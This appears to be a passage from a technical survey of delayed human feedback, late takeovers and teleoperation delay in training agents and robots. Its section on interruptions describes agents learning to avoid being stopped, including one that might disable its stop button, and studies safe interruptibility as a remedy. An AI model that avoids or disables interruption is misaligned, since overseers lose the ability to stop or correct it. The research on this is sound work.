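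A constant shift is equivalent to a delay distribution with all its probability at a single point, so each rating goes entirely to one step, right or wrong. With the log-normal delays and 150-millisecond steps from the table, the best possible shift would pick the intended step 22% of the time. That is more than the 15% average credit the intended step gets from a well-chosen window, but the other 78% of signals would give it no credit. GUIDE gathers a rating only about every half second, and with steps of that length the best shift would be right 61% of the time. Continuous rating also reduces the effect of small errors in the shift. While the pointer rests in one place, neighbouring steps get the same rating whatever the shift, so a wrong shift matters mainly around the moments when the trainer moves the pointer.

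Fifty adults with no experience of the method each trained agents for about ten minutes per game. A model that had learned to imitate their ratings then replaced them as training continued. In the maze games, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned by the same algorithm without a trainer. They also did far better than a modernized version of Deep TAMER. But Zhang and colleagues gave GUIDE the game's own rewards as well as the human ratings, while Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback, so the comparison can't show that a constant shift is better than a window.

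The study also measured the trainers' reaction times. Before the training, each person did six trials of clicking as fast as possible when a screen turned from yellow to green. People with quicker reactions tended to produce better agents in Hide-and-Seek, the fastest-changing of the games. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their ratings matched the agent's actions better. This is plausible, because everyone's ratings were shifted by the same one second, so a slower person's ratings would have landed on later steps. But the researchers compared several mental tests with several games, which will produce some links by chance. Quick people may also be better at judging a fast game. If better matching is the reason, the advantage of quick reactions should shrink in an experiment that sets the shift to each trainer's measured delay.

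### Feedback that goes out of date

A program can match feedback to the right step and still learn something the trainer no longer believes. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square without walking through green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, the dog took the same route for everyone, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen a bad dog rated its first step in that round +10 on average. Those who had seen an alright dog rated the same step −18, and those who had seen a good dog rated it −11.

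Trainers, then, judge an action against what the learner usually does. If the agent's policy changes before the feedback arrives, the feedback is relative to a policy the agent no longer follows. The policy changes little in half a second, but it can change a lot by the time a person reviews a day's work. Stored feedback also goes out of date. Deep TAMER stores early praise for clumsy attempts and keeps training on it after the trainer has come to expect more.

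In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found signs of such a change in the data from GUIDE's fifty trainers. The same person had often given very different ratings to almost identical stretches of play at least 100 time steps apart. Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within five-second windows, forming all 45 possible pairs from the ten successive ratings in each window. They trained a model only on which stretch in each pair the trainer had rated higher, and counted a difference of less than 5% of the scale as a tie.

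With data from the 15 trainers who had done best on the mental tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With data from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, but when Ji and Chen had the 50 trainers' models vote on each pair, it gave the best results throughout. Results got worse when they dropped the five-second limit and compared ratings from the whole session, which supports the idea that standards drift. Comparing nearby ratings doesn't correct a wrong time shift, though, because if someone's ratings are placed one second too late, both ratings in every pair are late by the same amount.

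Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that people in earlier TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. A late mistake may therefore get no feedback, and no method for dividing credit can make up for that.

The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discovery that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward as the main theoretical contribution of this line of work. It classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward with predicted human feedback, and COACH as a method that uses feedback to guide the policy directly.

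### Experiments that vary the delay

Few experiments have varied only the delay. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) did so, with a program in place of the human trainer. The agent searched for the goal in an 8-by-8 maze. The program sent +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 when it didn't. In some runs this feedback was immediate. In others it arrived on time with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1.

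One learner added the feedback to the reward for the step the agent had just taken. When the feedback came without delay, it learned better than the same learner with no feedback. With a delay of one or two steps, this advantage disappeared, even though the simulated trainer always applied its rule correctly. Arakawa and colleagues warn that feedback can make learning worse if the program ignores the delay.

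Their own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps two separate estimates for each action. Q predicts the game's long-run reward and H predicts the trainer's feedback, as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

where the weight α_h shrinks a little at every step, so that the trainer's influence fades. The program assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, which was wrong. It still learned better than the other methods, including when the simulated trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 rounds.

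Most of this improvement probably came from keeping the trainer's feedback separate from the game's reward and letting the feedback's influence fade, so the result may not show that a rough delay distribution is good enough. Spreading credit evenly over three steps always gives one-third of it to the right step, while giving all of it to the latest step is right 30% of the time, so the two methods are almost equally accurate on average. Spreading the credit also does little harm in a maze, where an agent on its way to the goal often makes several good moves in a row.

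*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), another survey, adds that the few test games were simple and that the simulated feedback may not resemble feedback from people. People lean towards praise, and their standards depend on the learner and change over time. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car using a real person's facial expressions as feedback. The car learned to find its way through a maze even though the software confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time. They did not vary the delay in that demonstration.

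More recently, Poole and Lee (2026) tested different assumed delays with real feedback in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*. A person rated recordings of imperfect attempts at a navigation task, in which the agent had to follow the right and bottom edges of an area to reach a goal. Poole and Lee then trained agents on the recordings and ratings, using credit windows of three different lengths.

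| Credit window | Attempts that reached the goal | Steps that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 69% | 12% |
| 600 ms | 71% | 10% |
| 1,000 ms | 76% | 12% |

These differences are small next to the variation between test runs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one window over another. The experiment may be an easy case, because an agent that follows a straight edge takes many similar steps in a row. Poole and Lee suspect that feedback matters most where an agent leaves the right path, and an experiment with feedback only around those points would test the window more strictly.

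Some evidence also comes from the reverse case, in which a machine gives people delayed feedback. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable device that plays a short sound when its wearer uses a word they want to avoid. In a pilot test with delays from 0.5 to 5 seconds, people became unsure which word the sound referred to once the delay passed 2 seconds, even though they knew what they had said and which words they were trying to avoid. A learning program that has only the times of the actions and the feedback would probably do no better with an agent that acts as fast as people speak.

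### What the time of a signal cannot recover

All these methods treat the delay as separate from the judgement, but people often wait on purpose. A trainer may see a robot drift slightly off course and respond only when it doesn't recover. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues that the timing of a correction reflects what the person thinks of the robot's behaviour, and that a program can learn from it. A single delay distribution cannot distinguish a trainer who saw a small error and waited two seconds before responding from one who took two seconds to notice a large error. The same difficulty arises in learning from late takeovers. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), a longer delay widens the range of steps that may have caused the problem.

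TAMER assumes that the trainer has one step in mind when giving feedback, which doesn't fit feedback on a long plan. Knox and Stone acknowledged that this assumption would sometimes be wrong but expected little harm, because TAMER spreads the credit over several recent steps. Their expectation is reasonable for a half-second manoeuvre but not for a minute-long route.

COACH partly solves this problem by letting the trainer praise a long stretch of actions at once, but the trainer cannot single out the part that went wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues added a button for strong praise, with λ set to 0.9999, so that the trace halves only about every four minutes. The trainer used it after the robot had followed a ball all the way to a cylinder, and the robot learned to go to the cylinder without the ball. But an action from a minute earlier still has 83% of the full weight, so a wrong turn along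 the way gets almost as much praise as the steps that worked. Strong blame for a failed plan would likewise fall on its good steps.

If the trainer doesn't notice an error, there is no feedback to match to it. TAMER and COACH both leave the policy unchanged when there is no feedback, so an unnoticed mistake has the same effect as an action the trainer chose not to comment on. Knox and Stone listed tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results as a problem for later work.

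People may take hours to discover such an error. If a developer objects to a coding agent's choice of component an hour after it was made, a 4-second window covers only what the agent did just before the objection. A wider window would hardly help, since an hour contains 3,600 steps at one step per second. The developer would have to find the choice in the agent's log and point to it, which makes a delay distribution unnecessary but requires a log that shows the choice and time to read it.

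## Learning from takeovers that come late

A takeover gives a learning program more information than praise or blame does, because the program can record what the person did at the controls and copy it. But people take time to react, so by the time the person takes over and the recording starts, the agent is usually in a worse position than when it made the mistake.

### What a takeover records

Imitation learning trains an agent to act as an expert would. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, an expert does the task while a program records each situation and action, and the agent learns to choose the same actions. When the agent makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation the expert never got into. It has no example to follow there, so it makes a bigger mistake.

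DAgger, an older remedy, lets the half-trained agent act and has the expert supply the correct action for the situations it reaches. In one version, control switches at random between agent and expert. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly when control switches this way. Much of their steering has no effect, which feels like a lag in the controls and may lead them to overcorrect. In human-gated DAgger, the expert watches the agent, takes over when it gets into danger and keeps control until the danger has passed. The program records the expert's actions only during these recoveries, adds them to the training data and retrains the agent.

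Kelly and colleagues trained cars to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. The team also trained a real car with simulated obstacles. It had no collisions and never left the road with HG-DAgger, had one collision and left the road once with DAgger, and had one collision and left the road six times with behavioural cloning. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to prove much. They also warn in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

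Suppose, for example, that a car 1.5 metres wide is in the middle of a 3-metre lane and starts to drift right at half a metre per second. Its side reaches the lane marking after 1.5 seconds. If the expert takes over after 0.4 seconds, the car is 20 centimetres off centre, and the program records a gentle correction to the left. If the expert takes over after 1.4 seconds, the car is 5 centimetres from the marking, and the program records a sharp turn. An agent trained on many such late takeovers learns to swerve back at the edge of the lane. It has no example of what to do when the car is 20 or 40 centimetres off centre and still pointing right. The car passes these positions again on its way back, but by then it is pointing left and the correct action is to straighten out.

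HG-DAgger also discards the agent's own steps, so the training data doesn't include the drift. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path until someone takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees, but it will keep veering off the path until someone takes over early enough to show it how to stay on it.

Late takeovers could also distort a safety measure. HG-DAgger trains several networks and measures the agent's uncertainty by how much they disagree. It sets the threshold between safe and risky situations at the average uncertainty during recent takeovers. In simulation, agents that started below this threshold had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as those that started above it. But if uncertainty grows as the car nears the edge, late takeovers will set the threshold too high, and Kelly and colleagues found that even a modest increase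 caused dangerous places to be classified as safe.

### Blaming the steps before a takeover

The steps that HG-DAgger discards contain the mistake. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) use these steps in a method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). EIL treats the expert's actions during a takeover as examples to copy, the agent's last steps before the takeover as bad, and the agent's earlier steps, which the expert let pass, as good enough.

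The program then learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and the agent picks the action with the lowest cost. With a fixed threshold B, the three groups become three conditions:

good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B

bad: Q(s, a) > B

takeover: Q(s, expert's action) < Q(s, any other action)

HG-DAgger uses only the takeover condition. In real and simulated driving tests, an EIL agent learned from scratch to avoid collisions with about one minute of expert control.

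The sorting assumes, as Spencer and colleagues state, that the expert takes over "as soon as" the agent leaves the region of acceptable behaviour. Suppose a mistake begins 20 steps before the takeover and the program marks only the last 5 steps as bad. It then marks the first 15 steps of the mistake as good enough, including the one that started it. EIL does more harm here than HG-DAgger, which would have ignored those steps. Marking the last 30 steps as bad would catch the whole mistake, along with 10 harmless steps. But if the expert took over after 3 steps, 27 of the 30 marked steps would be harmless.

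Some of these errors average out, as they do with late praise and blame, because the program marks harmless steps as good in runs without a takeover. But if the expert is late every time, this averaging doesn't correct how the program marks the start of a slow drift.

People supervising robots seem to wait before taking over. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, and they tended to take over once the robot had stopped making progress. A stall becomes visible only after it has lasted a while, so its cause probably came some time before the takeover. The corrections were also less expert than these methods assume, with the person's action better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of them.

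Delay also makes it harder to learn from the absence of a takeover. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how takeovers happen, so that steps without one are also evidence of how well the agent is doing. If the supervisor is often slow, an uninterrupted step is weaker evidence that the agent did well.

### Delay as tolerated error

Zhu and colleagues try to learn from late takeovers without assuming that the expert was prompt. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, or LfDI, treats delay as a matter of tolerance. They suppose that the expert has a private cost c* for each step, adds up the costs of the last w steps, and takes over at step t when

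c*(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c*(sₜ, aₜ) > α

An attentive expert steps in after a small error, so the threshold α is low. It is high when the expert is distracted, or has come to trust the agent and waits to see whether it recovers.

The program doesn't know c*, but it can rank stretches of behaviour. Suppose that stretch A ended in a takeover and stretch B did not, and that the expert was at least as tolerant during A as during B. Then

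cost of A > α during A ≥ α during B ≥ cost of B

so A must have been worse. If the expert was stricter during A, the program learns nothing from the pair, because A may have contained only a small error that the expert would have let pass during B.

A neural network learns its own cost function c from many such pairs. It adds up its estimated costs for each stretch, and if the total for A exceeds the total for B by d, the model gives a probability of

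1 / (1 + e^(−d))

that A was worse. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the known rankings. Nobody has to decide which steps before a takeover were bad, since the network can work out from many overlapping stretches which actions tend to raise the total.

Rankings alone don't determine the costs precisely enough, so Zhu and colleagues added a second training task. The program takes an expert action, changes it by a random amount, and trains the network to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. The policy then learns to copy the expert wherever there is an expert action and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere else. This gives the policy some guidance for the drift before a takeover, which HG-DAgger does not provide.

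The method needs to know α for each takeover. People are poor at giving exact numbers for such things, so the experts chose one of four labels afterwards:

| Label | Situation when the expert took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | A critical state that would end the run without immediate action |
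| 4 | Too late to save the run |

Experts can add the labels after all the driving is over, so the labelling itself doesn't require quick reactions.

To measure the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues used ordinary HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid to walk. The body is too complicated for a person to control, so a program played the expert. With equal amounts of expert data, the average reward was 4165 when takeovers came with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay. High delay reduced the reward by about 20% compared with low delay and roughly tripled the rate at which runs ended early. On high-delay data from only 150 takeovers, LfDI reached 3863, recovering more than half of the loss, although a method that required direct comparisons between stretches of behaviour came close, with 3739.

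People did act as experts in three simple driving simulations. The researchers asked them to tolerate more error as the agent improved, but delays also arose without prompting. Sometimes the experts didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited too long for the agent to correct it. The largest differences appeared on a four-lane highway:

| Method | Distance travelled | Crash rate |
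|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 |
| LfDI with imprecise labels | 706 | 0.58 |
| Direct comparisons by people | 513 | 0.83 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 |
| EIL | 130 | 1.00 |

The crash rate also counts runs in which the car left the road or drove on the wrong side. To make the imprecise labels, the researchers replaced the expert's judgement of each takeover with the level of tolerance they had asked for. This removed nearly half of LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger, so a large part of the benefit depends on experts judging accurately how late they took over.

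EIL failed here because it treated too much of the driving before each crash as good. Zhu and colleagues tried marking the last 5 or the last 30 steps as bad. They got poor results both when they marked all 30 as bad and when they marked everything outside the chosen window as good, and concluded that the 30 steps were a mixture of good and bad driving.

The highway is probably the most favorable case for LfDI. The agent drove badly there at first, which produced over 2,200 takeovers to learn from, and the LfDI car also drove a little slower than the HG-DAgger car. At a roundabout, the crash rates were 0.24 for LfDI, 0.30 for EIL and 0.36 for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, they were 0.40 for LfDI and 0.45 for HG-DAgger, and the two completed about the same share of turns.

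α measures tolerated error rather than time, so a designer who knows that supervisors respond in two seconds can't look up the resulting loss in these experiments. A slow drift may take ten seconds to reach label 1, while a car that cuts in front of another can bring about label 3 in half a second, even with an alert expert. The rankings remain valid in both cases, since they depend only on how bad things got before the takeover. All the experiments were also run in simulation, and on a real road the late takeovers that the method learns from would include real crashes.

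### Moving a correction to other steps

LfDI estimates how bad the earlier steps were, but not what the agent should have done in them. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, fill in the missing actions. They assume the expert responds to what happened k* steps earlier, where k* is an unknown reaction delay. In one of their driving sequences, the simulated car is already out of its lane in the first image, but the expert doesn't act until the fourth.

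The Backtracking technique rewrites the last M steps before a takeover, blending from the agent's action at the start to the expert's action at the end. Suppose the car was steering straight, at 0, four steps before the takeover, and the expert then steered left at −0.8. With even blending, the three steps in between become −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The agent now has examples of turning back before it reaches the edge.

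This works if the action M steps back was still correct and the right response changed smoothly from there. If M is too small, the blend starts from an action that was already wrong, and if M is too large, the program rewrites good driving. A fixed M suits an expert with steady reactions better than one whose occasional slow responses take several times as long as usual. The approach also suits steering better than choices with no intermediate options, such as whether to delete a file.

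Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The upper level picks a sub-goal, which is a situation to reach k steps later, and the lower level picks actions to get there. In training, the sub-goal is the situation the car actually reached k steps later. A late takeover changes the path, but if the car is back in its lane k steps later, the sub-goal is the same as after a quick takeover. A larger k gives the car more time to recover but makes the actions harder to learn. In the simulator, training with sub-goals was faster and gave better final results than learning from demonstrations alone. The sub-goals don't help if the expert fails to save the car, because the situation the car reached is then one to avoid.

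*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a program that predicts where the agent will be over the next ten steps, about a second, and draws this path on the expert's screen. If the path leads to a crash, the expert can take over before it happens. But if the expert always takes over early, the agent never gets into the dangerous situations and has no examples from them to learn from. The program therefore also applies the correction to the first L predicted situations, training the agent to prefer the expert's action to its own in each.

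That assumes the same correction would still be right a few steps later. A larger L covers more dangerous situations but makes the assumption less plausible, and Cai and colleagues proved a bound on the agent's shortfall that accounts for both effects. In their driving simulator, L = 4, which is less than half a second, worked best. With a program as the expert, leaving out the predicted situations cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. With a real person as the expert, the agent succeeded in 76% of test drives after 12 minutes of training, compared with 46% for the best of the older methods and 1% for EIL.

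Unlike backtracking, which uses made-up actions for situations that occurred, Predictive Preference Learning applies a real action to situations that were only forecast. Backtracking is meant for an expert who reacts late, whereas Cai and colleagues assume that the expert sees the danger in the forecast and knows the right response. They update the forecast only once a second, so a hazard that appears just after an update may not show up for almost a second. Forecasts of this kind help with dangers that a simple model can predict, such as a car on course to leave the road, but would help less with a sudden move by another driver. Cai and colleagues tested their method only in simulation.

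### Learning to avoid interruptions

An emergency stop gives the agent no action to copy, but the agent can still learn from it, for instance through a reward of −1 that trains it to avoid being stopped again. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show how this can go wrong in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They trained a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Under an existing method, RLIF, the spacecraft learned to avoid every stop by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

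If a supervisor objected at once to every wrong action, only the correct policy would avoid being stopped. A supervisor who objects to only one kind of mistake leaves many policies that avoid being stopped, most of them useless. RIFT, the method Pronovost and colleagues propose, chooses among them by penalizing the agent for moving away from a starting policy that already contains some information about the task. When they made every stop arrive a fixed number of steps late, RLIF performed worse and RIFT held up well. The supervisors in these tests were programs. RIFT also needs a reasonable starting policy, and it brought almost no improvement in a test where that policy had learned only from the stops.

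Interruptions can also change what an agent learns when nobody intends them to. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets 0. Outdoor work therefore brings only 0.5 on average, even ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay inside, although it did nothing wrong outdoors. An agent that learns to avoid interruptions might also learn to disable its stop button.

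Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary policy that takes over the agent's choices, so that it doesn't look like a feature of the world such as rain. Whether the bias then disappears depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the long-run value of each action by adding the immediate reward r to a discounted value for what comes next:

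Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a quiet place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step on a route where somebody often interrupts it. Without interruptions, the route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the quiet place is worth 1.8. If interruptions on the route are at least 50% likely and bring a reward of 0, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to prefer the quiet place. Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action next time, even if its current action was forced, so it still prefers the route. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change: after an interruption, it uses an action drawn from the agent's own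 policy instead of the forced one.

The learning program needs a record of which actions were forced. If a stop takes effect a few steps before the program registers it, the program will record those steps as the agent's own failures, and even Q-learning will lower its estimate of the value of what the agent was trying to do. Accurate timestamps would prevent this, but there are none when a person steps in front of a robot or unplugs it.

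The proofs also require that the agent can get from any situation to any other and that it keeps exploring. Interruptions therefore cannot be certain during learning, although their probability may approach 1. The bias fades only over time. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same can be done for methods that adjust the policy directly, such as COACH.

Frequent interruptions can hinder an agent's learning by preventing exploration. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while an automatic safety controller was ready to intervene. When the controller took full control at each danger, the agent at first needed fewer interventions, but then its value estimates became unstable and it stopped improving. The agent learned more reliably when the controller blended its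 commands with the agent's and gradually withdrew.

In safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent's reward is already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped, whereas in EIL, Spencer and colleagues treat every takeover as evidence of a mistake. If someone stopped the warehouse robot because it had started to rain, EIL would count working outside as a mistake. A safely interruptible agent with a faulty reward, on the other hand, would repeat the same mistake after every stop. The timing of an interruption doesn't show whether the agent had made a mistake, but the person who interrupted usually knows and could record the reason afterwards, as Zhu and colleagues' experts did with their delays.

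## Steering a machine through a delay

Someone who takes over a machine still has to steer it, and a delay can make steering hard. Engineers have studied this for more than sixty years in teleoperation, the control of machines from a distance. Much of the early interest came from space exploration. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round-trip time of a signal between the Earth and the Moon by relay satellite at five to six seconds. An operator on Earth who moved a robot arm on the Moon would have to wait that long to see it move.

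### Moving and waiting

In an MIT experiment described in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), people used a simple mechanical hand to grasp a small block. The hand could only move in two directions and close, and it responded up to 3.2 seconds late. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), a later study with simple and complex tasks, found that most operators came up with the same strategy by themselves. They made a movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next one.

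This strategy, move-and-wait, makes the time for a job predictable. In simplified form, the time is

T = T₀ + N × (delay + reaction time)

where T₀ is the time the job takes without a delay and N is the number of waits. Suppose that a job takes 5 seconds without a delay and needs 12 waits, and that the operator reacts in 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 1 second, the job takes about 19 seconds. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, it takes about 49.

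Black, a student of Sheridan's, tested the strategy on a more capable arm that could move and turn in every direction. To delay the picture, he ran a video tape from one recorder to another 26 inches away, so that each image reached the screen 3.5 seconds late. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate with a hole over a peg. All three used move-and-wait without being taught it. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long, a ratio that would change with the length of the delay. As in Ferrell's experiments, the time rose linearly with the number of waits.

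The delay slowed precise work the most. Final positioning took up a larger share of the total time with the delay. In the plate task, a tighter hole made little difference without the delay, but clearly slowed the students with it.

Waiting also caused problems. The students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could make their hands drift. Sometimes they pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could no longer move sideways, and they wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they noticed. Black had switched off the arm's force feedback, which would have let them feel the table. He recommended adding a brake to hold the control in place. He also recommended showing force on a simple visual display, because Ferrell had shown that feeding force back to the operator's hand after a delay can make the arm unstable.

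Black stopped and repeated any attempt in which a mistake changed the task, for instance by knocking the objects out of place. The tenfold increase therefore applies only to successful attempts. Failed attempts may matter more than slow ones to someone who takes over a misbehaving machine.

Move-and-wait works for blocks and pegs because they stay where they are while the operator waits. People use it so readily that researchers studying continuous steering have to prevent it. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes a test in which people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, with a set pace and a time limit to stop participants from pausing.

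### Why continuous correction oscillates

An operator who doesn't wait keeps correcting errors that she has already corrected. Suppose that a robot hand is 10 centimetres to the right of its target and that the operator's picture is two moves old. If each move shifts the hand by the whole error she sees, the error after each move is

0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40 centimetres

The first move puts the hand on target. But the picture still shows it 10 centimetres off, so she moves it 10 centimetres twice more. By the time the picture shows that the hand has gone too far, it is 20 centimetres to the left of the target, and her next corrections send it more than 20 centimetres to the right. If she corrected only a quarter of the visible error each time, the hand would overshoot by less than 2 centimetres and then settle.

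Gentle corrections are enough here because the error doesn't grow by itself. When a pole starts to topple, by contrast, a small lean soon becomes a large one. The simplest equation for steering such an unstable system through a delay is

x′(t) = p x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Here x is the error and x′ is its rate of change. Without correction, the error grows at the rate p. The operator applies a correction proportional to the error τ seconds earlier, and the gain k sets its strength.

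While the error changes slowly, the old error x(t − τ) is roughly x(t) − τ x′(t). Putting this into the equation gives

(1 − kτ) x′(t) = (p − k) x(t)

The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must be greater than p. The error then shrinks only if 1 − kτ is positive, which means that k must be less than 1/τ. Both conditions can hold only if p is less than 1/τ, or

pτ < 1

An exact analysis allows somewhat larger values of k but gives the same limit on pτ. Above that limit, a weak correction does not stop the error from growing, and a strong correction makes the error worse.

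An error that grows at rate p doubles every 0.69/p seconds, so an operator who corrects in this way can't control an error that doubles in less than about 0.69τ.

| Total delay τ | Fastest growth rate p | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 4 per second | 0.17 s |
| 0.5 s | 2 per second | 0.35 s |

The range of workable gains becomes narrow well before the limit. At pτ = 0.5, any gain between p and about 2.5p works. At pτ = 0.9, the gain must lie between p and about 1.17p, so an operator who exceeds the minimum gain by 20% loses control.

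The delay τ includes the operator's reaction time, transmission in both directions and the machine's own lag. A simple reaction takes roughly a quarter of a second, so a delay of 0.25 seconds describes an alert operator with a perfect connection, and 0.5 seconds allows another 0.25 seconds for the equipment. Machines with momentum have a different exact limit, but they also become uncontrollable if their errors grow too fast for the delay.

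An operator can sometimes lower p instead of shortening τ. For example, a car pointed slightly the wrong way drifts out of its lane half as fast at half the speed.

### Delays of less than half a second

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and still strayed farther from the route. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly from one tested delay to the next between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings showed signs of greater mental effort between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so people may have started working harder before their driving got worse.

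Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest allowable delay, partly because speed didn't fall significantly between 400 and 500. This is weak evidence for a limit, because a study of only ten people could easily miss a moderate drop in speed, and accuracy kept getting worse as the delay grew. The participants had also practised only without a delay. For remote surgery, *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) cites earlier findings that put the longest acceptable delay at 330 to 500 milliseconds.

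A delay that is acceptable for one task can ruin another. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that copies a person's body movements about 50 milliseconds behind the person. The researchers estimated from published videos that other systems lag by 178 to more than 700 milliseconds. The researchers then added artificial delays and ran ten trials of each task.

| Latency | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball on a paddle | Time to stack cubes |
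|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

Ten trials are too few to distinguish neighbouring rows with confidence, but a fall from eight successful returns to two is unlikely to be chance. The operator has only a short time to act before an incoming ball passes or a ball on a paddle rolls off. The cubes stay put, so the operator could still finish the job with a 200-millisecond delay, but took about a third longer.

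Almost all of the lag in such systems can come from sources other than the network. In many robots, the control program sends each joint a target position but not a target speed, so the joints trail behind a moving target. Adding the target's speed to the command cut the lag by about 70 milliseconds.

### Steering by prediction

An operator who knows how the machine behaves can work out where it is now instead of reacting to where it was. In the unstable system above, the present error is

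present error = e^(pτ) × error seen + effect of the commands sent since then

If the operator knows p exactly, remembers every command she has given, and nothing else disturbs the machine, she can work out the present error and steer by it as if there were no delay, so the limit pτ < 1 no longer applies.

In practice, mistakes in the prediction set a new limit. Suppose that she makes one quick correction, waits τ seconds to see its result and then makes the next. The error grows by a factor of e^(pτ) between the moment in the picture and her correction. If she misjudges the size of the correction by a fraction ε, she leaves ε × e^(pτ) of the error she saw. The error therefore shrinks from one round to the next only if

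ε < e^(−pτ)

At pτ = 1, she can be wrong by up to 37%. This limit falls to 14% at pτ = 2 and 5% at pτ = 3. With a half-second delay, pτ = 2 means an error that doubles every 0.17 seconds. Prediction can't help with surprises either. At pτ = 2, the effect of a gust of wind that hits the machine just after the moment shown in the picture grows to more than seven times its original size before she can respond.

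Move-and-wait can control some machines that continuous correction can't, because after each wait the operator sees the effect of everything they have done so far. Control engineers use a similar method, act-and-wait, in automatic controllers. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) propose adding an act-and-wait controller to a remote driving system to stabilise the car while a person drives it.

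Most people can't calculate such predictions in their heads, but a computer can draw them. *Review of Teleoperator Research*, a NASA publication, describes a predictive display in which the operator's commands go to both the distant machine and a computer model of it. The computer draws the model's position as a line figure over the delayed video. The figure responds at once, so the operator can guide it to the target without waiting for the real machine, which follows some seconds behind. In 1984, Noyes and Sheridan reported that such displays cut the time for simple manipulation tasks by more than 70%.

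The figure shows only what the model contains. If the gripper drops a block or hits an object missing from the model, the figure doesn't show it, and the operator learns of the accident from the video after the full delay. When Black's students jammed the gripper against the table, a predictive display without a model of the table would have shown the gripper moving freely. Predictive displays therefore suit known machines in well-mapped surroundings, and they help least with unexpected faults, which is when people tend to take over.

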